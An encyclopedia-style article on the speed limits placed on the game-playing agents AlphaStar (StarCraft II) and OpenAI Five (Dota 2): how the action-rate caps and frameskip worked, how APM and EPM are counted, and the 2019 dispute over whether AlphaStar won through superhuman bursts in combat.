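# Human-matched limits on the action rate and reaction time of game-playing AI

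## The games, the agents and the reasons for limiting their speed

The computer programs AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played video games against professional gamers in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2. Both games run in real time, so a player who acts more often or responds sooner has an advantage even without better judgement, and a computer can send commands far faster than a person can press keys. Both companies therefore slowed their programs before matching them against human players. In 2019, people publicly disputed whether DeepMind had slowed AlphaStar enough.

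### Two games without turns

Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a war game. In its usual competitive form, two players start at different points of a map, each with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and technology. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Each player picks one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. The game engine updates the world 22.4 times a second at the fast setting, and a match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers with this paper.

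Players see only the ground near their own units and must send a scout to see what the opponent is building. They call the hidden area the "fog of war". The camera view shows only one part of the map in detail at a time, beside a small overview of the whole, so players are always choosing where to look. They call managing the economy and the larger plan "macro", and controlling individual units in combat "micro".

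Valve's Dota 2 also has fog and no turns, but it is played by two teams of five, who defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. The game ends when one team destroys the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a single character, the hero, whereas a StarCraft player may direct hundreds of units. Players earn gold by killing small computer-controlled soldiers and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes.

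### What fast hands buy

A player's speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM), the number of commands the player issues per minute. Vinyals and colleagues put the human range in StarCraft II at roughly 30 to 300 APM, increasing with skill, and say professionals often briefly exceed 500.

A simple example shows why the extra commands are useful. Suppose ten soldiers face ten identical ones, each soldier fires once a second, and it takes ten hits to kill one. If one side spreads its fire evenly, all ten of its targets are still shooting after nine seconds. If the other side aims every gun at a single enemy, that enemy dies after one volley, the next dies a second later, and so on. The side that spreads its fire gets off 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 shots before its last soldier dies, but it needs 100 to wipe out its opponents. The other player wins with ten well-timed commands in ten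 seconds, even though the armies started equal. Pulling each wounded soldier out of range and sending it back a moment later takes two more commands per soldier and saves units that would otherwise die. Real fights also involve terrain, special abilities and a second battle elsewhere on the map, all of which require commands.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2019) notes that an outnumbered StarCraft player can often win by controlling units better. For years, simple bots had controlled dozens of units individually in combat, which no human can do.

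Dota 2 rewards raw speed less than StarCraft does. In August 2017, responding to OpenAI's first Dota program, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan argued that extra actions can achieve only so much when a player commands one character, and that a computer's real advantages are precise movement and exact knowledge of every health bar (*Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*). OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) similarly described the link between a player's skill and APM as weak, and put its bot's APM near that of an average human. This is one reason the later dispute over action rates was mostly about StarCraft, while the more pressing question for Dota was how quickly the program reacted.

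Speed alone did not win StarCraft matches. Before AlphaStar, the bots that hobbyists and researchers wrote for the original StarCraft and its sequel mostly ran on hand-written rules, and many had no limit on their action rate. In 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four of them in a total of 27 minutes at Sejong University in Seoul. One, from Norway, carried out 19,000 actions per minute, while a top human peaks at about 600, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" and blamed their defeat on an overcautious strategy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the *Nature* paper on AlphaStar's final results, reported that no earlier StarCraft bot had beaten even strong casual players, although the best of them issued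 tens of thousands of actions per minute or saw the whole map at once.

Those defeats show that acting at thirty times the human rate could not make up for a program's bad planning, but how much the same speed would help a program that planned well was still an open question. Nobody had such a program to test until 2018.

### How the agents learned to play

Both agents received data from the game instead of screen images. AlphaStar used a raw interface that listed units with their positions, health and other properties. It sent back commands naming the units, the action and the target, so it didn't have to aim a mouse or risk mistyping a key. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers at each step, describing what its team could see. Berner and colleagues explain that rendering every training game as images would have required many times more computation, and that they wanted to study strategic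 planning rather than vision.

To train the final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind first collected 971,000 replays (recordings of human games) from players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings and taught a neural network to predict what the human in each recording did next. This imitator alone ranked above 84% of players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives a score (here +1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and shifts towards the choices that scored well. The opponents were other versions of AlphaStar in a pool called the league, and some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. Throughout this stage, DeepMind penalized agents whenever their choices drifted from the imitator's. This penalty is a human prior, meaning a pull towards a policy learned from human replays.

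OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without imitating human players. Five copies of its network, which started from random values, each controlled one hero. The system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes wandered around the map in the first games but were using basic human strategies after several days. The score it learned from included gold, kills and deaths as well as victory. By April 2019, it had played about 45,000 years' worth of games in ten months.

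OpenAI also simplified the game. Its agent played only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some tasks, such as the order of purchases. To reduce technical work, Berner and colleagues excluded items that let a player control several units at once. This removed the part of Dota that most resembles commanding a StarCraft army, where a high action rate would have helped most.

Replays record the pace of human play, so an agent trained to imitate them tends to learn that pace too. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, attributed the agent's moderate average APM partly to its initial training by imitation. OpenAI Five learned from scratch through self-play and had no human pace to copy, so whatever kept it near human speed had to come from the way its engineers connected it to the game.

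### The matches, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI started with a reduced, one-on-one version of Dota and moved to full teams the next year. The dates below come from the match list in Berner and colleagues, the chronology in Korzekwa and the companies' announcements.

| Date | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2017 | OpenAI's 1v1 bot | Beats the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on stage at The International, Dota's main tournament |
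| 25 June 2018 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI announces the five-hero system, which has begun to beat amateur teams |
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Wins 2–1 in San Francisco against five strong players, four of them with professional experience |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Loses at The International to the team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar | Beats the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 in private |
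| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar | Beats the higher-ranked professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in private |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind reveals the ten wins; MaNa beats a newer version live |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beats the world champions, OG, 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Wins 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public |
| 10 July 2019 | AlphaStar | DeepMind and Blizzard announce anonymous games on the European ladder, the ranked online league |
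| 30 October 2019 | AlphaStar | *Nature* publishes the results: Grandmaster rank, above 99.8% of ranked players |

TLO specialised in Zerg but played AlphaStar as Protoss, the only race the agent could then play. The Dota victory of 5 August depended partly on the choice of heroes. OpenAI Five won the two games for which it picked its own heroes and lost the third, for which the audience gave it a deliberately bad set (OpenAI, 2018).

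The name AlphaStar covers programs that played under different rules. The December 2018 version could see all the visible parts of the map at once and had looser limits on its actions. After the January broadcast, critics objected that it had won through superhuman speed and precision. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind gave the ladder version a camera view and tighter action limits, which it set in consultation with professional players. Anyone describing how humanlike AlphaStar's play was therefore needs to say which version they mean. The same applies to OpenAI Five, whose reaction time OpenAI lengthened between June and August 2018.

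### Why limit the speed at all

Neither game has a rule against playing fast, and speed is part of the skill among human players. DeepMind nevertheless treated limits as part of the problem. In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues argue that people play StarCraft with physical limits on how fast they can react and act, that the designers built the game around those limits, and that "removing those constraints changes the nature of the game". For example, a fragile unit that is deadly under perfect control can be fairly priced as long as no player can control thirty of them perfectly. If one player can, the unit is far too cheap. In their earlier paper, DeepMind and Blizzard made a related point about the controls. They argued that players who must use a camera and a pointer have to divide a limited number of actions between strategy, economy and army, and that this division is much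 of what makes the game interesting.

A second argument for the limits is that winning through speed mainly shows that computers are fast, which was already known. Korzekwa writes that an AI that wins by being quicker, or by tracking more things at once, is less interesting than one that makes better decisions. Both companies wanted to claim that their agents made better decisions. DeepMind attributed the ten wins to superior large-scale and small-scale strategic choices rather than to click rate or reaction time. OpenAI said in July 2018 that its agent's strength came more from training in teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

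Victories over professionals cannot settle such a claim, because good execution can make up for weak judgement. The 1v1 bot of 2017 beat SumaiL, then the top player of that format, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. Visitors to The International then played it more than 1,000 times and found several reliable ways to win. In one, described in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), players lured a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Limiting a bot's speed can make such weaknesses easier to see, though it does not fix them.

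One weakness of the argument is that professionals also owe some of their wins to fast hands. Korzekwa concedes that speed can make up for poor strategy and strategy for a lack of speed, though nobody has measured how much of one offsets a lack of the other. Even if limits keep an AI's speed near a human level, its games won't test decision-making alone, because games between humans don't either.

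Unlimited speed also makes many strategies pointless. Vinyals and colleagues observe that the older bots' superhuman abilities "invalidate certain strategies" as well as spoiling the comparison with people. Much of human StarCraft consists of overloading the opponent. A raid on the workers at one end of the map works because the other player is looking at the other end. Against an opponent that can deal with both ends at once, the raid just wastes units. After losing 5–0, MaNa told DeepMind he had realised "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". Unlimited speed also makes the game less useful for research, since a program that can win every battle through perfect control gains little from learning to scout, deceive or change its plan.

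Developers limited how often agents act for engineering reasons as well as fairness. If an agent acted at every step of the game, each match would become an extremely long chain of decisions and much harder to learn from. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, gives this as a reason for spacing out actions and adds that acting at every step would be unfair to humans. Berner and colleagues likewise had OpenAI Five act only on every fourth frame, both to run the games faster and to bring its reactions closer to a human's. Some of the limits would probably have existed in some form even without matches against professionals.

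## How the caps on action rate worked

The simplest way to slow a game-playing program is frameskip, which lets it observe and act only on every nth frame. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues had their StarCraft II agents act on every eighth frame. They put this at about 180 actions per minute (APM), a reasonable pace for an intermediate player (at 22.4 frames per second, the exact figure is 168). Human players act at a modest rate while their bases grow, then several times faster when a fight starts, but an agent under this rule cannot speed up. For AlphaStar, DeepMind instead used a rate cap, which limits how many actions an agent can take in a given period but lets it choose when to take them.

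### A counter between the agent and the game

In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues describe a "monitoring layer" that every AlphaStar action passes through on its way to the game. A simple version of such a layer keeps a list of recent actions and the times at which they happened. Whenever the agent sends a new command, the layer does three things:

1. It deletes every entry older than the window, for example five seconds.
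2. It counts the entries that remain.
3. If the count is below the cap, it passes the command to the game and adds it to the list. Otherwise it drops the command.

A layer with several windows runs the same check for each, and a command has to pass all of them.

Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar team with David Silver, said that DeepMind's layer ignored commands over the cap. They weren't queued, so the units carried on with their previous orders, and the agent had to send the command again once it had room under the cap. An agent that used up its allowance on trivial orders at the start of a fight therefore couldn't give important ones a moment later. The *Nature* paper calls this an "action economy" that requires the agent to prioritise.

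### The first caps

After the January 2019 broadcast, a member of the public asked Vinyals why AlphaStar had seemed to play at far above 180 APM for long periods. He replied that the agent had played under four simultaneous caps, each of which he stated as a rate over a window of time. Multiplying the rate by the length of the window gives the number of actions the cap allowed.

| Window | Cap as a rate | Actions allowed in the window | Gap between actions if evenly spread |
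|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 | 100 ms |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 | 150 ms |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 | 188 ms |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 | 200 ms |

Vinyals said that the values came from human statistics and that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard about them. The caps sensibly allow short bursts, since the agent may act for five seconds at twice the rate it may sustain for a minute.

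None of the four caps limits how closely one action may follow another, a weakness that allows bursts above the nominal rate. The burst figures below are calculated from the caps and the game's speed, not measured. At 22.4 steps per second, a game step lasts about 45 milliseconds. If the agent sends one action per step, it uses the 50 actions it is allowed every five seconds in 2.2 seconds. During that burst it acts at a rate of 22.4 × 60, or about 1,340 actions per minute, more than twice the nominal 600. The cap permits this as long as the agent sends nothing for the remaining 2.8 seconds.

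A live agent may have been slightly slower than that. Silver said the neural network took around 50 milliseconds to compute each action. If it computed actions one after another, it could take at most 1,200 per minute, and the 50 actions would take 2.5 seconds.

The longer windows only slightly limit how often the agent can do this. It can start two full bursts five seconds apart, issuing 100 commands in 7.2 seconds and using up the 15-second allowance. Alternatively, it can issue a full burst every ten seconds for the entire game without breaking any of the caps, since that comes to at most 100 actions in any 15 seconds, 150 in any 30 and 300 in any minute. With fifty commands, the agent can pull 25 wounded soldiers out of a firing line and send each back in.

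### The tighter cap of 2019

DeepMind limited the version that played on the European ladder to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. At one action per game step, the agent can use all 22 in just under a second, but it can then take only duplicate actions for about four seconds. It can repeat this cycle twelve times a minute, for a total of 264 non-duplicate actions.

The new cap kept the top speed at about 1,340 actions per minute but made the bursts less than half as long. The allowance for five seconds fell by 56%, while the allowance for a full minute fell by only 12%, from 300 actions to 264. DeepMind had aimed the change at short bursts, which critics of the January matches had identified as the problem.

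In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals says there were also longer windows, "just to ensure the average action rate is also reasonable". He says the agent's rate never spiked to anything DeepMind considered statistically too high compared with good players. The article doesn't give the lengths or limits of these windows. They could have restricted the agent further only if they allowed fewer actions than the five-second cap already did over the same period, for example fewer than 66 in 15 seconds or fewer than 132 in 30.

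### Fixed and sliding windows

A programmer can implement "22 actions per five seconds" with either a sliding window or a fixed one. The layer described earlier uses a sliding window, so at each new command it counts the actions in the previous five seconds. A fixed window is slightly easier to program but much looser. It divides the game into blocks (0 to 5 seconds, 5 to 10 seconds and so on) and resets the count at the start of each block.

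The reset allows two bursts back to back. Suppose an agent under the first caps sends nothing until 2.8 seconds into a block, then sends 50 actions before the block ends. The counter resets, and the agent immediately sends 50 more. Each block contains 50 actions, the most the cap allows, but the agent has sent 100 in about 4.5 seconds. That is 1,200 APM over the period from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, double the nominal limit. The other windows don't prevent this, because the 15-second cap allows exactly 100 actions. Under the later cap, the same timing allows 44 actions in two seconds. A sliding window would delay the second burst until five seconds after the first one started, when the first one's actions would begin to drop out of the count.

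There is little evidence on whether DeepMind used a fixed or a sliding window. The *Nature* paper's phrase "per five second window" could describe either. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that Vinyals said AlphaStar can never take more than 22 actions within a space of five seconds. Taken literally, this describes a sliding window, since a fixed one would allow 44 actions in some five-second stretches. But it is a journalist's paraphrase of an interview, and people also describe fixed windows this way.

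### What counts as one action

A cap of 22 actions per five seconds equals 264 actions per minute (APM), but the *Nature* paper reports peaks of 621, 755 and 1,192 APM for the same agent, depending on the race it played. These figures are compatible because the game counts actions differently from the cap.

According to *Actions per Minute* on Liquipedia, a competitive gaming wiki, there is no standard algorithm for calculating actions per minute (APM), and the result depends on which kinds of action a tool records. StarCraft II counts selecting units, a right-click, and a command without a target, such as "stop", as one action each. A command with a target, such as "attack there", counts as two, and camera movements do not count.

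AlphaStar's cap used a larger unit of action. The layer counted each raw-interface command, with its units, ability and target, as one action, whereas a human player has to select the units, press a key and click on the target. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, one agent action counts as up to three actions in the game's APM counter. At that rate, 22 agent actions in five seconds count as up to 66 in-game actions, or 792 APM.

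AlphaStar's limit of 264 actions per minute is up to three times higher in the game's units, which are also the units of the human averages of 234 to 317 APM. The cap was therefore less strict than a direct comparison of the numbers suggests.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* allows a rough comparison with human players in the agent's units. Its dataset contains games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. To shorten the recordings, the researchers kept only the game steps on which the player acted, which cut the length by a factor of twelve. One step in twelve is about 112 steps per minute. This figure is derived from the dataset and assumes one action per step, but it suggests that the 2019 cap allowed more than twice the average pace of strong human players.

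The first caps look even looser under the same conversion, since fifty agent actions in five seconds could appear as 150 in the game's counter, or 1,800 APM. When a viewer objected that AlphaStar had gone well over 600 APM for five seconds in the broadcast, Vinyals answered that Blizzard's counter applies multipliers to some actions, which explains the number on the screen. But if the human statistics behind the caps were in the game's units while the caps were in agent actions, DeepMind allowed the agent up to three times the human rates it meant to copy.

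The 2019 cap counts actions differently from the game in two ways, with opposite effects. It covers only non-duplicate actions, so repeated commands can add to the game's count without using up the allowance. AlphaStar's actions include a "repeat" setting that issues the same command several times. Camera moves use up the allowance although the game doesn't count them, so each time the agent looks at another part of the map, it has one fewer command for its army.

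### Measured rates on the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues published the distribution of APM for the final AlphaStar and for human players in games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. DeepMind's David Choi, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, wrote in a master's thesis that these are the rates "as reported by StarCraft II", so they follow the game's rules for counting actions. The 99.9th percentile is the value that only one reading in a thousand exceeded.

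| Race | Player | Average APM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

AlphaStar's figures are lower than the humans' in every column, which supports the paper's statement that its peak rates were substantially lower. The gap varies widely by race, with AlphaStar's maximum 15% below the human maximum for Terran, 66% below for Protoss and 72% below for Zerg.

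The human maxima are a poor basis for comparison, though. A rate of 4,199 APM is 70 actions per second, or about three for every step of the game, and nobody makes 70 separate decisions in a second. Most of those actions probably come from Zerg players holding down a key to repeat the same order, which lets them produce units in large batches. Rock Paper Shotgun also noted that humans are more likely to waste actions by spamming a command. The 99.9th percentile is less affected by extreme readings, but it still includes spam clicks.

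AlphaStar's peaks are consistent with the cap if duplicates are taken into account. The game's replay viewer shows a current APM averaged over the last five seconds. If DeepMind's peaks are readings of this kind, 22 actions counted three times each give a ceiling of 792 APM. The Terran and Protoss maxima of 755 and 621 fall below it, but the Zerg maximum of 1,192 and 99.9th percentile of 823 exceed it. Repeated production orders are the most likely reason, since human Zerg players show the same excess over players of the other races. A fixed window or a shorter measuring interval would also allow readings that high.

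In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared AlphaStar's action rates with those of their own Zerg agent, built with similar methods at the Chinese company Tencent. They list AlphaStar's average as 259 APM and 211 EPM (effective actions per minute, which leaves out commands that change nothing), so nearly a fifth of AlphaStar's actions were redundant by that count. They also give its maximum EPM as 823, but in the *Nature* paper 823 is the 99.9th percentile of its APM, so they may have misread the figure. TStarBot-X averaged 232 APM and peaked at 609, about half of AlphaStar's peak rate. It won eleven of twelve games against two Grandmaster players, so an agent trained along AlphaStar's lines can evidently play Zerg at a high level with that lower peak, although TStarBot-X played on a single map and without a camera restriction.

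The cap had little effect on AlphaStar's average action rate. With each action, the agent also chooses how many game steps to wait before it observes the game again, and Vinyals and colleagues report an average wait of about 370 milliseconds. That allows roughly 160 agent actions per minute, well below the cap of 264. The agent first learned these waits from human replays, and Silver explained that reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten them. DeepMind also found that the version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation played no worse with the cap than without it. The cap therefore mattered mainly when an agent would otherwise have acted much faster than usual.

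Vinyals and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison. They call the conversion between agent actions and the game's APM "non-trivial" and point out that a computer can precisely execute a different action at every step. A human who reaches 700 APM is often repeating one command, while an agent at the same APM may be giving a new, precise command each time.

### OpenAI Five's ceiling

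Frameskip already limited OpenAI's agent, so OpenAI did not need an action counter. Dota runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acted on every fourth frame, so each hero could take at most 7.5 actions per second, or 450 actions per minute (APM). OpenAI reported this theoretical maximum in June 2018, together with an actual average of around 150 to 170 APM. Both figures are per hero, so the team of five could reach 2,250 APM, but a human team also has five players.

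A frameskip and a rate cap restrict an agent at different timescales. The next table gives the most actions each rule permits, assuming sliding windows and leaving out duplicates. All the entries are derived.

| Agent | In 1 second | In 5 seconds | In 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II agents of 2017 | 2–3 | 14 | 168 |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 22–23 | 50 | 300 |
| AlphaStar, 2019 ladder version | 22 | 22 | 264 |
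| OpenAI Five, per hero | 7–8 | 37–38 | 450 |

OpenAI Five had the loosest limit of the four over a full minute, but in a single second it could take only about a third as many actions as either version of AlphaStar. Its networks also set how many frames to delay each action, so two consecutive commands could be less than four frames apart. Under both sets of caps, AlphaStar could save unused actions during a quiet period and use them in a fight, but OpenAI Five could not.

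The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because an action in Dota is an order to a single hero, while one AlphaStar action can move an entire army. OpenAI Five used only about a third of its allowed actions on average, although it had no human pace to copy. A plausible explanation is Irpan's point that extra actions add little when controlling a single hero.

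## Bursts and effective actions in the AlphaStar matches

When DeepMind revealed AlphaStar's ten wins on 24 January 2019, it attributed them to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The agent had averaged 277 APM in its games against TLO and MaNa, while MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind gave these averages on a chart showing how often each of the three acted at each rate. It also reported that AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to respond, and that a new agent with a camera view rated almost as highly in internal games as one that saw the whole map.

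DeepMind had compared agents with and without the camera advantage, but it reported no such comparison for speed, for example between AlphaStar and a copy with half the action allowance. Its argument about click rate relied on the averages and the chart.

### Low averages and high peaks

TLO's average of 678 APM over whole games is too high to measure how fast he played. According to Korzekwa, a very fast human can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and exceed 600 for five seconds at a time. On 29 January, DeepMind added a clarification under the chart, attributing TLO's figure to his rapid-fire hotkeys and the way he had set up his control groups (sets of units assigned to a key for quick selection). Irpan (2019) explains that these key bindings produced many actions that did nothing, and that MaNa's numbers are a better guide to professional play.

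Without TLO, the chart compares AlphaStar only with MaNa. AlphaStar's average was 29% below MaNa's, but Irpan points out that its distribution had a longer tail, with peak rates well above MaNa's. Viewers of the broadcast saw the agent's APM reach 900 and then 1,500 during fights. Since one AlphaStar command can count as three actions, even 1,500 APM for five seconds may be only about 42 commands, within the January cap of 50.

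Such bursts are so short that they have little effect on an average. Suppose a player gives 150 commands per minute for ten minutes, except for a five-second burst at 600 per minute in each of six fights. The bursts raise the average for the game only from 150 to about 173 APM, even if they decide every fight.

DeepMind conceded this point in the last sentence of its clarification, writing that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than both players", but it did not change its conclusion about click rate.

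Irpan thought that everything DeepMind had said was true, but that people were angry because AlphaStar did things humans can't do after DeepMind had implied it wouldn't. DeepMind had given that impression by telling viewers that the agent's APM was below the professionals' and that professionals had helped to choose its limits. He suspected that nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM throughout, since DeepMind would never have described that as human speed. The games columnist Shamus Young took a similar view in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*. He objected only to claims that made it sound as if the agent played under humanlike restrictions, not to the agent itself or even to match conditions that favoured it.

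### Effective actions

The clarification's phrase "effective APM" refers to EPM, a measure that StarCraft players already used. If a player gives N commands in T seconds and R of them are redundant, then

APM = 60 × N / T

EPM = 60 × (N − R) / T

Two players who each give 50 commands in five seconds both have an APM of 600, but their EPM can differ. If one of them sends an army to ten places in turn and clicks five times on each, 40 of those clicks are repeats, so this player's EPM is 120, while a player who gives 50 different orders has an EPM of 600.

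Human players produce many redundant commands. Korzekwa averaged 50 APM in a normal game against StarCraft II's built-in opponent, and 130 in another game where he added spam clicks and pointless switches between control groups. He thought the two games went about equally well, although he did not keep up the spam during combat.

Software has to guess which commands were effective, because a replay file records the commands a player gave and not what they achieved. *APM types*, a guide to the measures in one replay-analysis tool, describes rules for doing this. One rule discards commands that the game marked as failed, which happens when a player holds down a key and sends several in the same instant. Another discards some orders that the player cancels too quickly. Rules like these work poorly when a player presses the key for a new worker ten times while waiting for enough minerals. Only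 the last press builds anything, but people can disagree about whether the other nine were wasted or were a sensible way to get the worker as early as possible.

EPM also counts all useful commands equally, however hard they are to give. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which the Finnish champion Serral reached 600 APM. About a third of the 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. Each successful repeat produces a soldier, so it counts as effective, but it takes much less effort than picking one injured unit out of a crowd. With the right computer settings, a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 APM.

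Neither measure shows what a player neglected in order to act quickly somewhere else. *APM is not everything in StarCraft* (Weber, 2011) points out that players of the original StarCraft who put too much effort into controlling units in combat can fall behind in their economy, and that a higher APM does not always bring more wins. Determining whether AlphaStar's speed was superhuman when it mattered therefore required looking at what both sides were doing during their fastest moments.

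### Korzekwa's replay study

In September 2019, Korzekwa examined the AlphaStar replays that DeepMind had released. He had first surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an online group, and got 20 usable answers. Of twelve possible reasons for the result against MaNa, the respondents rated AlphaStar's peak APM and its view of the map as the most important. Their answers showed how the matches had looked to people, so he checked them against the replays.

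He began with the second game against MaNa, which he divided into five-second intervals. AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. AlphaStar's fastest interval reached 495 APM and MaNa's 615, so on both measures the human was faster. (DeepMind's averages for the two players are about one and a half times as high. They cover more games, and replay tools also count actions differently from the game.)

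MaNa and AlphaStar were doing different things when their action rates peaked. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa guesses that he was warming up his fingers or keeping himself occupied. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. In those few seconds it steered its units past dangerous positions, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies, used a special ability to lift other enemies off the ground, sent units after MaNa's workers and kept its own production going.

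To learn how fast humans act in combat, Korzekwa then asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, and found 51 tournament replays that featured them. He dropped replays that the current version of the game could not open or that repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and stopped once he seemed to have enough, which left 15. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks in action rate, watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, and added two to four more readings from combat. He took similar readings from AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa.

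The table gives his main results. The right-hand column converts each rate into the number of actions in five seconds.

| Five-second reading | APM | Actions in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, frequent peaks outside combat | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals, typical peaks in combat | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Professionals, highest combat rate Korzekwa could be confident of | 400–450 | 33–38 |
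| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 | 18 |
| AlphaStar, lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

Some human combat readings were higher than 450 APM, but Korzekwa found that the players were also spam-clicking or training new units, so he could not say how much of the rate came from the fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and on six it stayed above 500 for longer than five seconds. He saw no spam clicks or control-group switching in these bursts. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, and that its advantage over MaNa was at least large enough to have "substantially influenced the match".

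The results also suggest what went wrong with the January caps, which DeepMind took from human statistics. Professionals do reach the five-second limit of 600 APM, but in Korzekwa's sample they did so outside combat, often with idle or repeated key presses. A cap based on such peaks lets an agent make useful actions at that rate in combat. DeepMind never published the statistics, so it isn't certain that it set the cap this way.

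Korzekwa lists several weaknesses in his method:

- He relied on a small number of Reddit users and friends to identify fast players and may have missed some.
- He judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and he is not an expert at the game.
- His software placed events a few seconds away from where they happened, which is a serious error when each interval lasts only five seconds.
- The five-second interval was itself somewhat arbitrary. He used it because other people in the StarCraft community did.
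- The software left out some actions, such as camera movements, and he did not check its code to see what else it ignored.

The judgements by eye and the timing errors matter most, because together they could have led him to record a burst of production as combat, or the reverse, and the human figures depend heavily on that distinction. The other weaknesses are less damaging. He was looking for unusually fast players, which should have raised the human figures and narrowed the gap. Five-second intervals also tend to understate AlphaStar's quickest bursts, since an agent that sends 40 commands in two seconds and then waits for three gets the same reading as one that spreads them evenly over all five. Because he measured both sides with the same software, he avoided the mismatch between DeepMind's definition of an action and the game's.

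Korzekwa's sample was small, though: five AlphaStar games, all against the same opponent. It also shows how fast AlphaStar was when it won, not how fast it had to be to win. Korzekwa had expected the comparison to be easy, since a replay is just a list of commands, but by the end he thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed.

### Pietikäinen's argument

Korzekwa's study came eight months after the matches, but the best-known criticism appeared within days, in an article by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who called himself a layman with no expertise in AI or StarCraft. The blog Boing Boing summarised it on 27 January 2019, two days before DeepMind added its clarification. Pietikäinen claimed that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had failed to restrict it to what a human can physically do and most likely knew this, and that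 the cause was a bad habit the agent had learned from people.

His explanation of the cause is the most original part of the article. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Human players spam-click, so the replays that DeepMind used for training were full of redundant commands.
2. AlphaStar learned to play by imitating those replays and learned to spam-click as well.
3. Later training failed to remove the habit.
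4. Under a strict cap, spam clicks would have used up much of the agent's allowance and left too few commands for playing well.
5. DeepMind therefore loosened the cap.
6. The looser cap also let the agent fill its allowance with useful commands during a fight, and it developed strategies that depended on doing so.

The replays and Korzekwa's measurements support the claim about speed, and DeepMind accepted in its clarification that the agent's effective bursts were sometimes faster than both professionals'. The replays also show that the limits failed to keep AlphaStar within human speed in combat, at least as far as anyone has measured human speed. But they can't show what DeepMind's staff knew, or why they chose those caps. Pietikäinen admitted that he relied on inference for that. A critic in the forum thread under Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman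 speed after all* (2019) quoted his phrases "pure speculation" and "I can't prove all of my core claims", and complained that Pietikäinen could have tested his claims on the published replays but had not.

People who discussed the article online disagreed about what DeepMind knew. Some thought the company had set out to mislead, because anyone who knew StarCraft would have seen that average APM was the wrong number to show, and the team certainly included such people. Irpan mentions that Vinyals had once been the best player of the original StarCraft in Spain. The team also had five weeks to study the replays between AlphaStar's fifth win over MaNa, on 19 December, and the broadcast.

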